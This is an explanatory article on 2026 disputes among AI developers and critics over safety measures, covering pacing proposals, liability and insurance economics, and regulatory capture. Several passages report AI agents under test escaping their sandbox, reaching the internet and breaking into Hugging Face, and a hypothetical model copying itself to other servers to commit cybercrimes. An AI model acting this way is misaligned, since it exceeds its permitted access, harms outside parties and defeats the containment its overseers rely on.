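# Opposition to AI safety measures among AI developers, and fatalist views of AI risk

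## What is being opposed, and by whom

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In 2026 these are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, most of which buy chips from Nvidia. Some of their leaders believe their products carry catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. Others in the industry think this fear is misplaced or that acting on it would do no good. The two sides argue about safety measures, which are any tests, safeguards, release conditions, delays or legal duties meant to reduce harm from an AI system.

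Opponents in this debate object to particular safety measures, often while supporting others, and hardly any of them oppose safety itself.

### Five kinds of safety measure

Internal testing, in which a company's own staff check a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, is the oldest and least disputed safety measure. In July 2026 OpenAI tested two models, one of them unreleased and adjusted to refuse fewer requests, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must find and exploit flaws in real software. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, because the solutions might be there. People on every side now cite this incident,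 which also shows that testing a dangerous ability can do damage if the containment fails.

In outside evaluation, people who do not work for the company do the checking. The most intrusive form is the embedded evaluator, an outside inspector with access similar to an employee's. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) says the plan gives evaluators offices, badges and company laptops. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the companies have delivered all of it, since they also have trade secrets to guard.

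Conditions on release set out what must happen before a model is used, including inside the company that developed it. Internal use matters more than it once did because developers now use their models to build the next ones. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic has set itself a rule of this kind. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not let that model do research aimed at making later models more capable.

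A voluntary delay is a simpler measure. Anthropic, for example, postponed pretraining its next model (the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

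Legal duties bind a company whether or not it agrees with them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that says which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them, and to report serious incidents to the state. Companies can comply merely on paper here too. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own.

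### What the proposals of 2026 ask for

Most of the 2026 dispute is about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safeguards can keep up. Four texts define it, and their proposals are quite different.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026 and signed by more than a thousand employees of frontier companies, asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun human understanding and control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. If so, the tools have to exist before anyone needs them. OpenAI replied at the time that the world would need to pace AI "at some point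 in the future" (The Business Times, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort*).

Some six weeks later Amodei wanted the slowing to start. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And the Hugging Face incident had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had assigned to them. A more capable swarm with the same faults, he feared, might within 6 to 12 months be able to take over much of the internet. That is a worry from the head of an interested company and not a measured forecast, but he drew a definite plan from it:

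1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Pacing in this sense means that companies keep training models but take the time they need to make each one safe, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend).

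The essay of 30 November turns the plan into an outline for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a fuller account of their terms:

1. Risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, well before any public release, together with reports of serious incidents.
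2. Mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk were unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators at every frontier company.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, developers could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to advance its successors.
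5. Capability thresholds. A model that crosses one without matching progress in safety could not go ahead. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, and would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency.

The law would cover only frontier companies, leave their liability for harm intact, and set a floor that individual states could exceed. It would be paired with tighter controls on chip exports to China. Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian country might then get there first. He proposes no values for the thresholds, though these would determine the pace. He concedes that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to require.

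A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose limits on how smart a superintelligence may become relative to people, and would let those limits rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, the first of which depends on whether humans can still monitor what the model does. Their proposal is bolder than Amodei's outline in one respect, because it would cap even a perfectly aligned system. They argue that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

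Their preferred measure is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

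Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They rely on shared standards and give governments no specific role. But OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in September, ABC News reported, so this omission should not be read as opposition to legislation.

### Degrees of opposition

People who oppose one AI safety measure, such as testing, legislation or a coordinated slowdown, may accept another. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds that every developer has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace, and he opposes a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, sees no need for new regulation and would apply existing cybersecurity and liability law first, but his company formed a coalition in July to develop AI safety and security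 tools. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to licensing. In August he complained that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that test drivers and register cars. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, countered that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

People can also support a law without being very afraid of AI. Senator Mark Warner dismissed much of the doomsday talk but still wanted Congress to set AI safety standards by the end of the year, according to a Reuters round-up published by TimesLIVE in September.

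Fewer people reject all three. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who funds AI companies, comes closest. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he lists "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the slogans of a campaign against technology and says that any slowing of AI will cause deaths.

Others find the pacing proposals far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* sets out their case and also reports a complaint from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy organisation. Bullock says that Anthropic has so far backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only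 where catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei's November essay takes the opposite position on both points. Bullock suggests writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Until that happens, the essay is better evidence of what Amodei will say in public than of what Anthropic will do, and the same caution applies to the other positions described here.

### Fatalism, pessimism, determinism, accelerationism

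Objections to safety measures often rest on beliefs about the future that are easy to confuse. Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Pessimism is the belief that a bad outcome is likely, whether or not action could make it less likely. Technological determinism is the belief that technology follows its own course, which human choice can at most delay. Accelerationism about AI is the belief that people should develop AI as fast as possible.

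Pessimists, fatalists and determinists make claims about what will happen, while accelerationists make a claim about what ought to be done. Suppose a town is about to get electric scooters for hire. A pessimist expects many broken wrists and asks the council for a speed limit. A fatalist expects the same number of broken wrists with or without a limit, so he doesn't ask for one. A determinist thinks scooters will fill the streets sooner or later and that a ban would only delay them by a year, but she may be happy about this and may think that helmets prevent injuries. An accelerationist wants the scooters out this week, because every month of delay deprives people of a quick way to get to work.

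A pessimist about AI thinks the chance of disaster is high if nobody acts, say 80 percent, but may think that action could reduce it to 30 percent and work hard to achieve that. A fatalist thinks the chance is the same whether or not people act. Amodei rejects the fatalist view when he denies that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the odds depend on how people build and govern the technology. A person's estimate of the risk therefore doesn't show whether they are a fatalist, since a fatalist could put it at 80 percent or at 5.

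### Who stands where in December 2026

Three people in the table have moved towards restraint during 2026. Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. In June he wanted mandatory tests and for the government to be able to block models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and by September he also wanted a slower pace. Altman's company went from supporting pacing "at some point" to supporting it now. Demis Hassabis, Alphabet's chief scientist and the former head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July a standards body that would test models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, and in September he welcomed Amodei's plan with reservations.

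Huang's statement to Congress, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*, shows that he has not changed his position. Microsoft was represented in the September round-up by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, rather than by its chief executive, Satya Nadella. Suleyman took no side there on pacing.

| Who | Position | Date of statement | Earlier position | Source |
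|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No new AI regulation; America must win the AI competition | September and early December 2026 | Unchanged; championed open-weight models (free to download and run) in July | TimesLIVE; Los Angeles Times |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company should see to its own safety; no coordinated slowdown | September 2026 | Unchanged; argued in July for spreading access | TimesLIVE; Axios |
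| David Sacks, investor | Against a licensing office for AI | August 2026 | – | Kahn |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Any slowing of AI costs lives | October 2023 | – | His manifesto |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | "Dario is right" | September 2026 | Backed a six-month halt in 2023 | TimesLIVE |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Limits on superintelligence relative to people; safeguards at each threshold | 30 November 2026 | Changed; in July OpenAI put pacing in the future | OpenAI |
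| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Binding law with tests, a speed limit and pacing; no pause | 30 November 2026 | Changed; saw little sense in slowing in 2023 | Amodei |
| Demis Hassabis, Alphabet | Amodei's plan points the right way; details remain open | September 2026 | Changed; proposed a testing body in July | TimesLIVE |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Shares the concern for safe management; wants talk of AI consciousness out of training documents | September 2026 | – | TimesLIVE |

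## The view that AI risk is overstated and existing incentives are enough

Some opponents of pacing think that the danger is small and that companies already have good reason to deal with it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta are the most prominent, and two well-known computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, share much of their outlook. They argue that forecasts of disaster have little to do with science, and that a company whose AI does harm will lose customers and face lawsuits, so it will take care without a new law. The second argument depends on the first, because a company can't lose more than it has, however much harm its AI does.

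### The case its holders make

Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned on 23 November (NPR, *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO*, 2026), is the bluntest of the four. In a September interview for CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he put the chance that the world ends in 2030 at zero. He would rely on existing liability law and on the companies themselves. He thinks a company should stop to fix any fault it notices, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). Weeks before the CBS interview, he had said that developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). The two remarks are compatible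 because he would let each company decide whether to slow down.

Huang explained his reasoning to Ezra Klein of the New York Times in a podcast released on 23 September. He sees AI as software that has no will of its own and pursues whatever goal people have set, so he treats controlling it as an engineering task of isolating the system, testing it, and holding it back until it passes. He said that 80 per cent of Nvidia's research and development goes into verification, the checking of a chip before it ships, as 董 reports in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. He estimated that AI developers spend about 80 per cent of their effort on new capabilities and 20 per cent on safety evaluation, and he wants that ratio to reverse gradually. If his estimate is anywhere near right, it counts against the view that existing incentives are enough, because those incentives produced the ratio he wants to change.

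Huang takes a strict view of laboratories whose engineering fails. He first compared AI to robotaxis, which he said no one should sell before they can drive safely. Klein replied that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a rule about sales would not have stopped them. Huang then said that a laboratory must find the cause of such a failure and change its methods, and that one that cannot contain its own systems should close, according to Clubic's *IA dangereuses*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, says Huang becomes a "safety hawk" at this point because he comes from a business where the product has to work every time. But Huang's rule works only if the laboratory recognises that it has lost control and acts on it. Klein asked what happens if developers can't tell whether a system is safe, or if competition keeps them from slowing down, according to 冷眸 (2026), in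 *黄仁勋最新访谈*.

Huang would accept new rules for particular products, such as self-driving cars, and he supports independent auditors, as Dina (2026) notes in *'Don't ship the product'*. He objects most to companies that ask for regulation while also asking for exemptions from existing law. Amodei's September essay asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could cooperate on safety, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that AI firms he hasn't named have asked for liability shields, according to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*. Huang's objection to liability shields is strong, because a shield would remove the incentive he relies on. That objection does not apply to Amodei's November outline, which leaves liability intact. An antitrust waiver is also different from a liability shield, because without one, competitors who agree to slow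 down may be breaking antitrust law, whatever their motive.

Zuckerberg's argument relies more on customer demand. In a 15 September post, quoted at length in Asianet Newsable's *Zuckerberg counters call to slow AI, says labs have incentive for safety*, he argued that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. He said alignment is therefore becoming one of the main things that separate a good product from a bad one, and "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". He added that developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He also said that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months, and he recommended outside evaluators.

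Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, still acknowledge that AI carries risks. Zuckerberg said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving users and not to recursive self-improvement. Wang called a race towards such self-improvement "one of the riskiest pathways for potential loss of control", according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. Zuckerberg seems to fear concentrated power most. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he writes that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not led to safe outcomes in the past, and that he can't understand why people who expect AI to make much of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it.

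LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 and was Meta's chief AI scientist, now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity. He argues more broadly that AI becomes more capable gradually and people develop countermeasures along the way, so a harmless system never suddenly becomes an unstoppable one.

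Ng, who helped start the Google Brain research group, makes a similar argument by comparing AI to aeroplanes. In New Delhi in October, he said that nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly, but engineers found and fixed one problem after another and now control them pretty well. He said AI is "in the middle of that process", according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). In September he had called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", while accepting that AI brings real dangers such as cyberattacks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*.

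The comparison with aeroplanes works when each failure is small enough to survive and engineers have time to correct it before a much more powerful version arrives. A plane crash kills hundreds of people at most and leaves wreckage for investigators to study. Those who fear catastrophe doubt that either condition will hold for AI, particularly if AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Aviation also doesn't rely on manufacturers' incentives alone. Public authorities certify an airliner before it carries passengers, which is closer to Amodei's proposal than to Huang's.

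LeCun and Ng also question the motives of people who warn about AI, though they disagree about the effect of the warnings. Ng thinks talk of extinction is excellent publicity and persuades investors that the technology must be powerful. LeCun calls it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Perhaps it impresses investors and frightens everyone else, but we can't judge the size of the danger from either effect. Huang sells chips and would lose sales in a slowdown, but we can't judge the danger from his motives either.

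NDTV Profit reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Huang told Klein that a figure of 10 per cent has no scientific basis. He is right that nobody has calculated it from past cases, because there are none, but that is also true of his own figure of zero, which covers only the years to 2030.

### How customers and courts make a company careful

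The incentive argument describes a chain of events:

1. An AI system harms somebody. An agent that pays household bills, say, sends a month's rent to the wrong person.
2. The customer sues the company or moves to a competitor, and other customers hear about it.
3. The company loses money.
4. To avoid losing more, it spends more on testing. It stops when another dollar of testing would save less than a dollar of expected losses.

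If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will take as much care as is best for society. Economists can prove this, but only for an ideal world in which everyone is rational and well informed, the courts work properly, and companies can pay what they owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines what happens to frontier AI companies when those assumptions fail. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer, though he states that the company didn't fund the research.

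His review of the economic literature supports part of Zuckerberg's argument. When the people at risk are the company's own customers, they will pay less for a dangerous product, and in simple models this can partly or wholly replace the threat of a lawsuit as an incentive for safety. Where products are close substitutes, companies may compete so hard on safety that they spend more on it than it is worth. An AI agent that keeps misreading instructions is well suited to this kind of market pressure, because its owner will notice and can switch to another.

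The effect weakens when customers can't see how safe a product is. It also weakens when safety depends on research that a company must pay for in advance, because each company in a crowded market sells less and earns less back on that research. Reputation also does less to keep companies careful as competition grows. These limits matter for frontier AI, where a user can tell whether an agent booked the right hotel but not whether the laboratory's test environment is secure.

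Lawsuits can hurt a large company. TechCentral.ie's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* notes that Meta agreed in August to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. But the settlement came long after children had begun to use the products. Klein told Huang that banks and their executives also faced legal liability before 2008 and still took the risks that led to the financial crisis.

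### Damage larger than the company

Economists call a company judgment-proof when its assets are too small to compensate the people it harms. Even a very rich company would be judgment-proof if it caused a large enough disaster.

Suppose that a developer is worth $1 trillion and that its next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 billion. But the developer can lose at most its $1 trillion value, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. That limit includes losses from both lawsuits and departing customers.

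In general, let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *D* the damage and *W* the company's worth. The expected harm is *p* × *D*, while the company expects to pay at most *p* × *D* or *p* × *W*, whichever is smaller. With *p* at 1 per cent and *W* at $1 trillion, this gives:

| Damage if disaster happens | Expected harm | Most the company expects to pay | Share of the harm it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
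| $0.5 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion | 100% |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $10 billion | 20% |
| $50 trillion | $500 billion | $10 billion | 2% |

A safeguard that costs $20 billion and halves the risk in the bottom row would spare the world $250 billion of expected harm and the company $5 billion. A company that weighed only its own money would not buy it.

The share in the last column doesn't depend on the probability, so it is still 2 per cent if the chance of disaster is one in a million. But the expected harm is then $50 million and the expected loss $1 million, and a government might reasonably leave a gap that small alone. The incentive argument therefore can't reassure anyone who sees a worrying chance of AI causing a disaster on this scale, unless Huang or LeCun first persuades them that the risk is tiny.

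Trout points out a partial offset: a company that a disaster bankrupts would have lost its prevention money anyway, which makes prevention slightly cheaper for its owners. In the example above, the discount is only about one cent on the dollar, because there is a 1 per cent chance that the dollar would have gone to victims. The problem therefore remains for rare disasters. Trout reports strong evidence of it from studies of environmental damage, and Judson Boomhower's research on drilling companies suggests that compulsory insurance can help.

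### Outsiders, untraceable harm and final harm

An AI accident may harm people who never bought anything from the company. Trout separates these accidents from those that harm customers, and he finds that liability matters more for outsiders because they can't protect themselves by choosing another company. One of his examples from 2025 is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Customers couldn't have prevented this by buying something else, since the model isn't yet for sale. Zuckerberg's point about agents that don't do what their users ask also doesn't cover harm to outsiders, such as when an agent helps its user defraud a stranger, as the user asked.

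Victims also need to know whom to sue. If only one in four can prove which model caused the damage, the company will expect to pay for only a quarter of it, however rich it is. Criminals who use AI have no reason to say which system they used, and with an open-weight model there may be no record on any company's servers. Accidental harm can also be hard to attribute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* describes a rise in cyber incidents in November, mostly accompanied by assurances that there had been no attack and that AI had overloaded a system, or a system had crashed because its operators had to patch it in a hurry. If AI finds software flaws so quickly that a hospital installs a patch without testing it and loses its records, it is not obvious whom the hospital should sue.

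Finally, courts award compensation after the harm has happened, which is little use to people who have died. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit can't deter a company from causing that harm. Executives have another reason to be careful, since they would die too, but this only motivates those who think the danger is real. Trout adds that a young industry with overconfident founders is likely to underestimate rare disasters.

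He proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure themselves against catastrophic risks, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. Developers would then pay regular premiums for a remote risk, and the insurer could charge careful companies less. Developers won't buy enough of this cover voluntarily, because they gain nothing by insuring against sums that they could never be made to pay. But a fair premium for the $50 trillion disaster would be $500 billion, half the company's value, and no insurer could pay the claim. Compulsory insurance therefore looks most useful for disasters that would bankrupt a developer but that an insurer could still cover.

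### The intrusions of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested the incentive argument in practice. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, and CBS News mentions six other incidents at the company. Between July and September, it also came to light that test agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google had entered outside companies' systems.

LeCun told Forlini that the agents in these events did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He calls the incidents "totally preventable". Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible. Ng says that when someone dents a wall with a hammer, nobody blames the hammer, and he warns that businesses have an incentive to plead "my rogue AI did it". The damage was limited. Nvidia bought Hugging Face in September for $13 billion,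 so the intrusion can't have ruined the business. On this view, the incident belongs in the top row of the table, among harms that a large company can pay for and learn from.

That explanation is reasonable, and some people who are far more worried than LeCun agree with it. Forlini reports that an OpenAI safety researcher also named the laboratories' poor grasp of cybersecurity as a main reason why AI may do "great harm to the world". But if the incidents were so easy to prevent, why didn't the companies prevent them? OpenAI already had to worry about losing customers and breaking the law, as did its competitors. A mistake that four of them made is hard to blame on one company's careless management. Speaking at the same conference as Huang in September, Amodei urged companies to examine their own records before attacking a competitor's, and he admitted that Anthropic was not perfect.

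Defenders of the incentive argument can answer that incentives lead companies to correct their behavior after the first accidents. Some evidence supports this. Ng credits OpenAI with now taking the security of its agents much more seriously. OpenAI paused some of its training, and around the end of September it withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment failures, according to Mowshowitz. It offered a cheaper model in the meantime and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Losing a flagship launch is a real setback, but OpenAI accepted it while Congress was holding hearings and the public was alarmed, so it is difficult to say how much pressure from customers or fear of lawsuits contributed. Investors also still seem interested in the industry, since Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing in November.

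The legal consequences are less clear. Huang wants existing liability law to come first, and he told Klein that companies whose experiments do damage face both civil and criminal liability. But hearings in Congress don't award damages, and lawsuits take years. The obvious plaintiff in the July case is Hugging Face, which Huang's company, Nvidia, has owned since September. That makes Nvidia the company best placed to use liability law, but it also sells chips to the companies that Hugging Face might sue.

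## The view that safety laws would entrench the largest companies

Some opponents of AI safety laws accept that powerful models need checking but expect the laws to shield the leading companies from competition. They fear regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to serve their own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, and frontier developers have revived this suspicion by publicly asking for rules. By July 2026 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had each proposed a way to regulate frontier models, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* remarked that the people with the most money and computing power were lobbying hardest for regulation.

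### How rules can help the companies that ask for them

Much of the cost of obeying a safety law is fixed, whatever the company's size. Suppose testing, record-keeping and legal advice cost $10 million a year. That would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 50 per cent for a start-up with $20 million. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff they would need for a complex certification process.

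Europe's data protection law of 2018 offers some evidence that this can happen. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the law took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became more concentrated. But unlike most of the AI laws described below, that law applies to small firms as well as large ones.

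The second burden is delay, which is David Sacks's main complaint about a "DMV for AI". He predicts long queues of models awaiting tests and approval, and thinks this would also handicap America against China. A leading company can sell its current model while the next one awaits approval, but a start-up with one product and enough cash for a year would use up a quarter of that cash during a three-month delay.

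Few people outside the frontier developers know how to test a frontier model, so officials will probably ask those developers for help writing the rules. *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, by the reporters Kalley Huang and Mike Isaac, describes doubts about METR and Redwood Research. Amodei mentioned these two non-profits in connection with embedded evaluators, and critics consider them too close to Anthropic. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, wants regulators to choose people the companies don't know. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading companies "a cartel by any other name".

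A safety law could also rule out open-weight releases without mentioning them, by requiring developers to monitor how a model is used and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A developer can do both if it keeps the model on its own servers, but neither once it has published the parameters. Sacks says that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

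Marc Andreessen combined these worries in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), using a distinction from the economist Bruce Yandle. When American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays, Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds and bootleggers supported it because it brought them customers. Andreessen accepts that some people who warn about AI are sincere, like the Baptists. But he thinks the bootleggers usually win, and that in AI they are chief executives who want a government-approved cartel. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), he and his partner Ben Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate its development. That would spare small developers, but rules about use would come too late for dangers that arise while a company is still testing a model, as in the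 Hugging Face break-in.

### Would a slowdown preserve the leaders' advantage?

Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, has a narrower objection. He supports independent evaluation but opposes limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). His objection is harder to answer than Sacks's, because a deal among the laboratories might be illegal without an antitrust waiver.

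Smaller developers say such an agreement would hurt them. David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best. He says in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that whoever had the strongest model on the day of a freeze would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, expects that locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging an illegal deal to slow development.

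Whether Bellamy is right depends on who has to slow down. If his institute and OpenAI both stop, the gap stays at six months. If OpenAI must wait three months before building on a new model and the institute doesn't have to, the gap could shrink to three. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called the pacing campaign "a ninja move", but he also warned that coordination could give open-source AI an advantage. That warning and Bellamy's claim can't both be true of the same agreement. A pacing rule that binds only frontier companies is more likely to help the followers, as long as the leaders don't get to decide which companies count as frontier.

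In Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, Sacks also says that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down on their own if their unreleased models are truly dangerous, without asking for special regulatory treatment in exchange. Doing so would settle doubts about their sincerity, but it would not slow down other companies.

### Exemptions, restaurants and other people's money

In August, before Sacks's "DMV" remark, Amodei answered criticism from the investor Gavin Baker by writing that the effect of regulation "really depends" on what it contains. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, usually by exempting companies below a certain revenue or models below a certain training cost. He added that AI concentrates economic power anyway, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power.

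Thresholds deal well with fixed costs. If a law starts to apply at $500 million in annual revenue, the $10 million cost in the example above would be at most 2 per cent of a covered company's revenue. That would be a nuisance, but it would hardly keep companies out of the market. Thresholds do less about the other two problems. A company that grew large enough to be covered would join the same queue as OpenAI, but without OpenAI's older models to bring in revenue while it waited. It would also have to follow rules that its larger rivals had helped to write.

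Kahn responds to the concern about queues with the example of San Francisco's restaurants, which must follow rules on food, labour and product liability. Large chains probably find that easier, and the rules may keep some restaurants from opening, but the city still has more than 3,000. He thinks the public is plainly better off with the rules. The comparison is fair for the cost of compliance but weaker for waiting times, because a city can train more food inspectors fairly quickly, while few people can test a frontier model. A government could shorten the queue by licensing several testing organisations, or by letting a model go ahead if the tester missed a deadline.

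Opponents of regulation have financial interests too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, including OpenAI, and Cohere sells models that compete with those of the leading laboratories. Huang, in turn, has accused laboratories of stressing security problems because they plan to sell security products. These suspicions may all be correct, but they are poor guides to a particular law, because every side has a reason to want its preferred version and companies can also capture policy by keeping rules weak. Reading what the law requires, and of whom, is more useful.

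### SB 1047: the bill that set the pattern

Much of the present argument repeats a fight over one Californian bill. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
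- keep the ability to shut the model down completely;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect employees who raised concerns.

The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

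Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, campaigned against the bill. LeCun, Ng and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote against it, as did Google, Meta and OpenAI. Those three companies' opposition counts against the view that safety laws favour the largest companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, supported the bill, and so did Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

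Both sides disputed what the bill would do. Three of the opponents' claims mattered most:

1. **Developers could go to prison.** An early version required companies to make certain statements under penalty of perjury, which would have applied to deliberate lies. Honest mistakes would not have counted. Wiener removed the perjury provision in August.
2. **Start-ups would suffer.** Hardly any start-up spends $100 million on training one model. The critics had a better argument about the future, since a company might reach that sum after a few good years.
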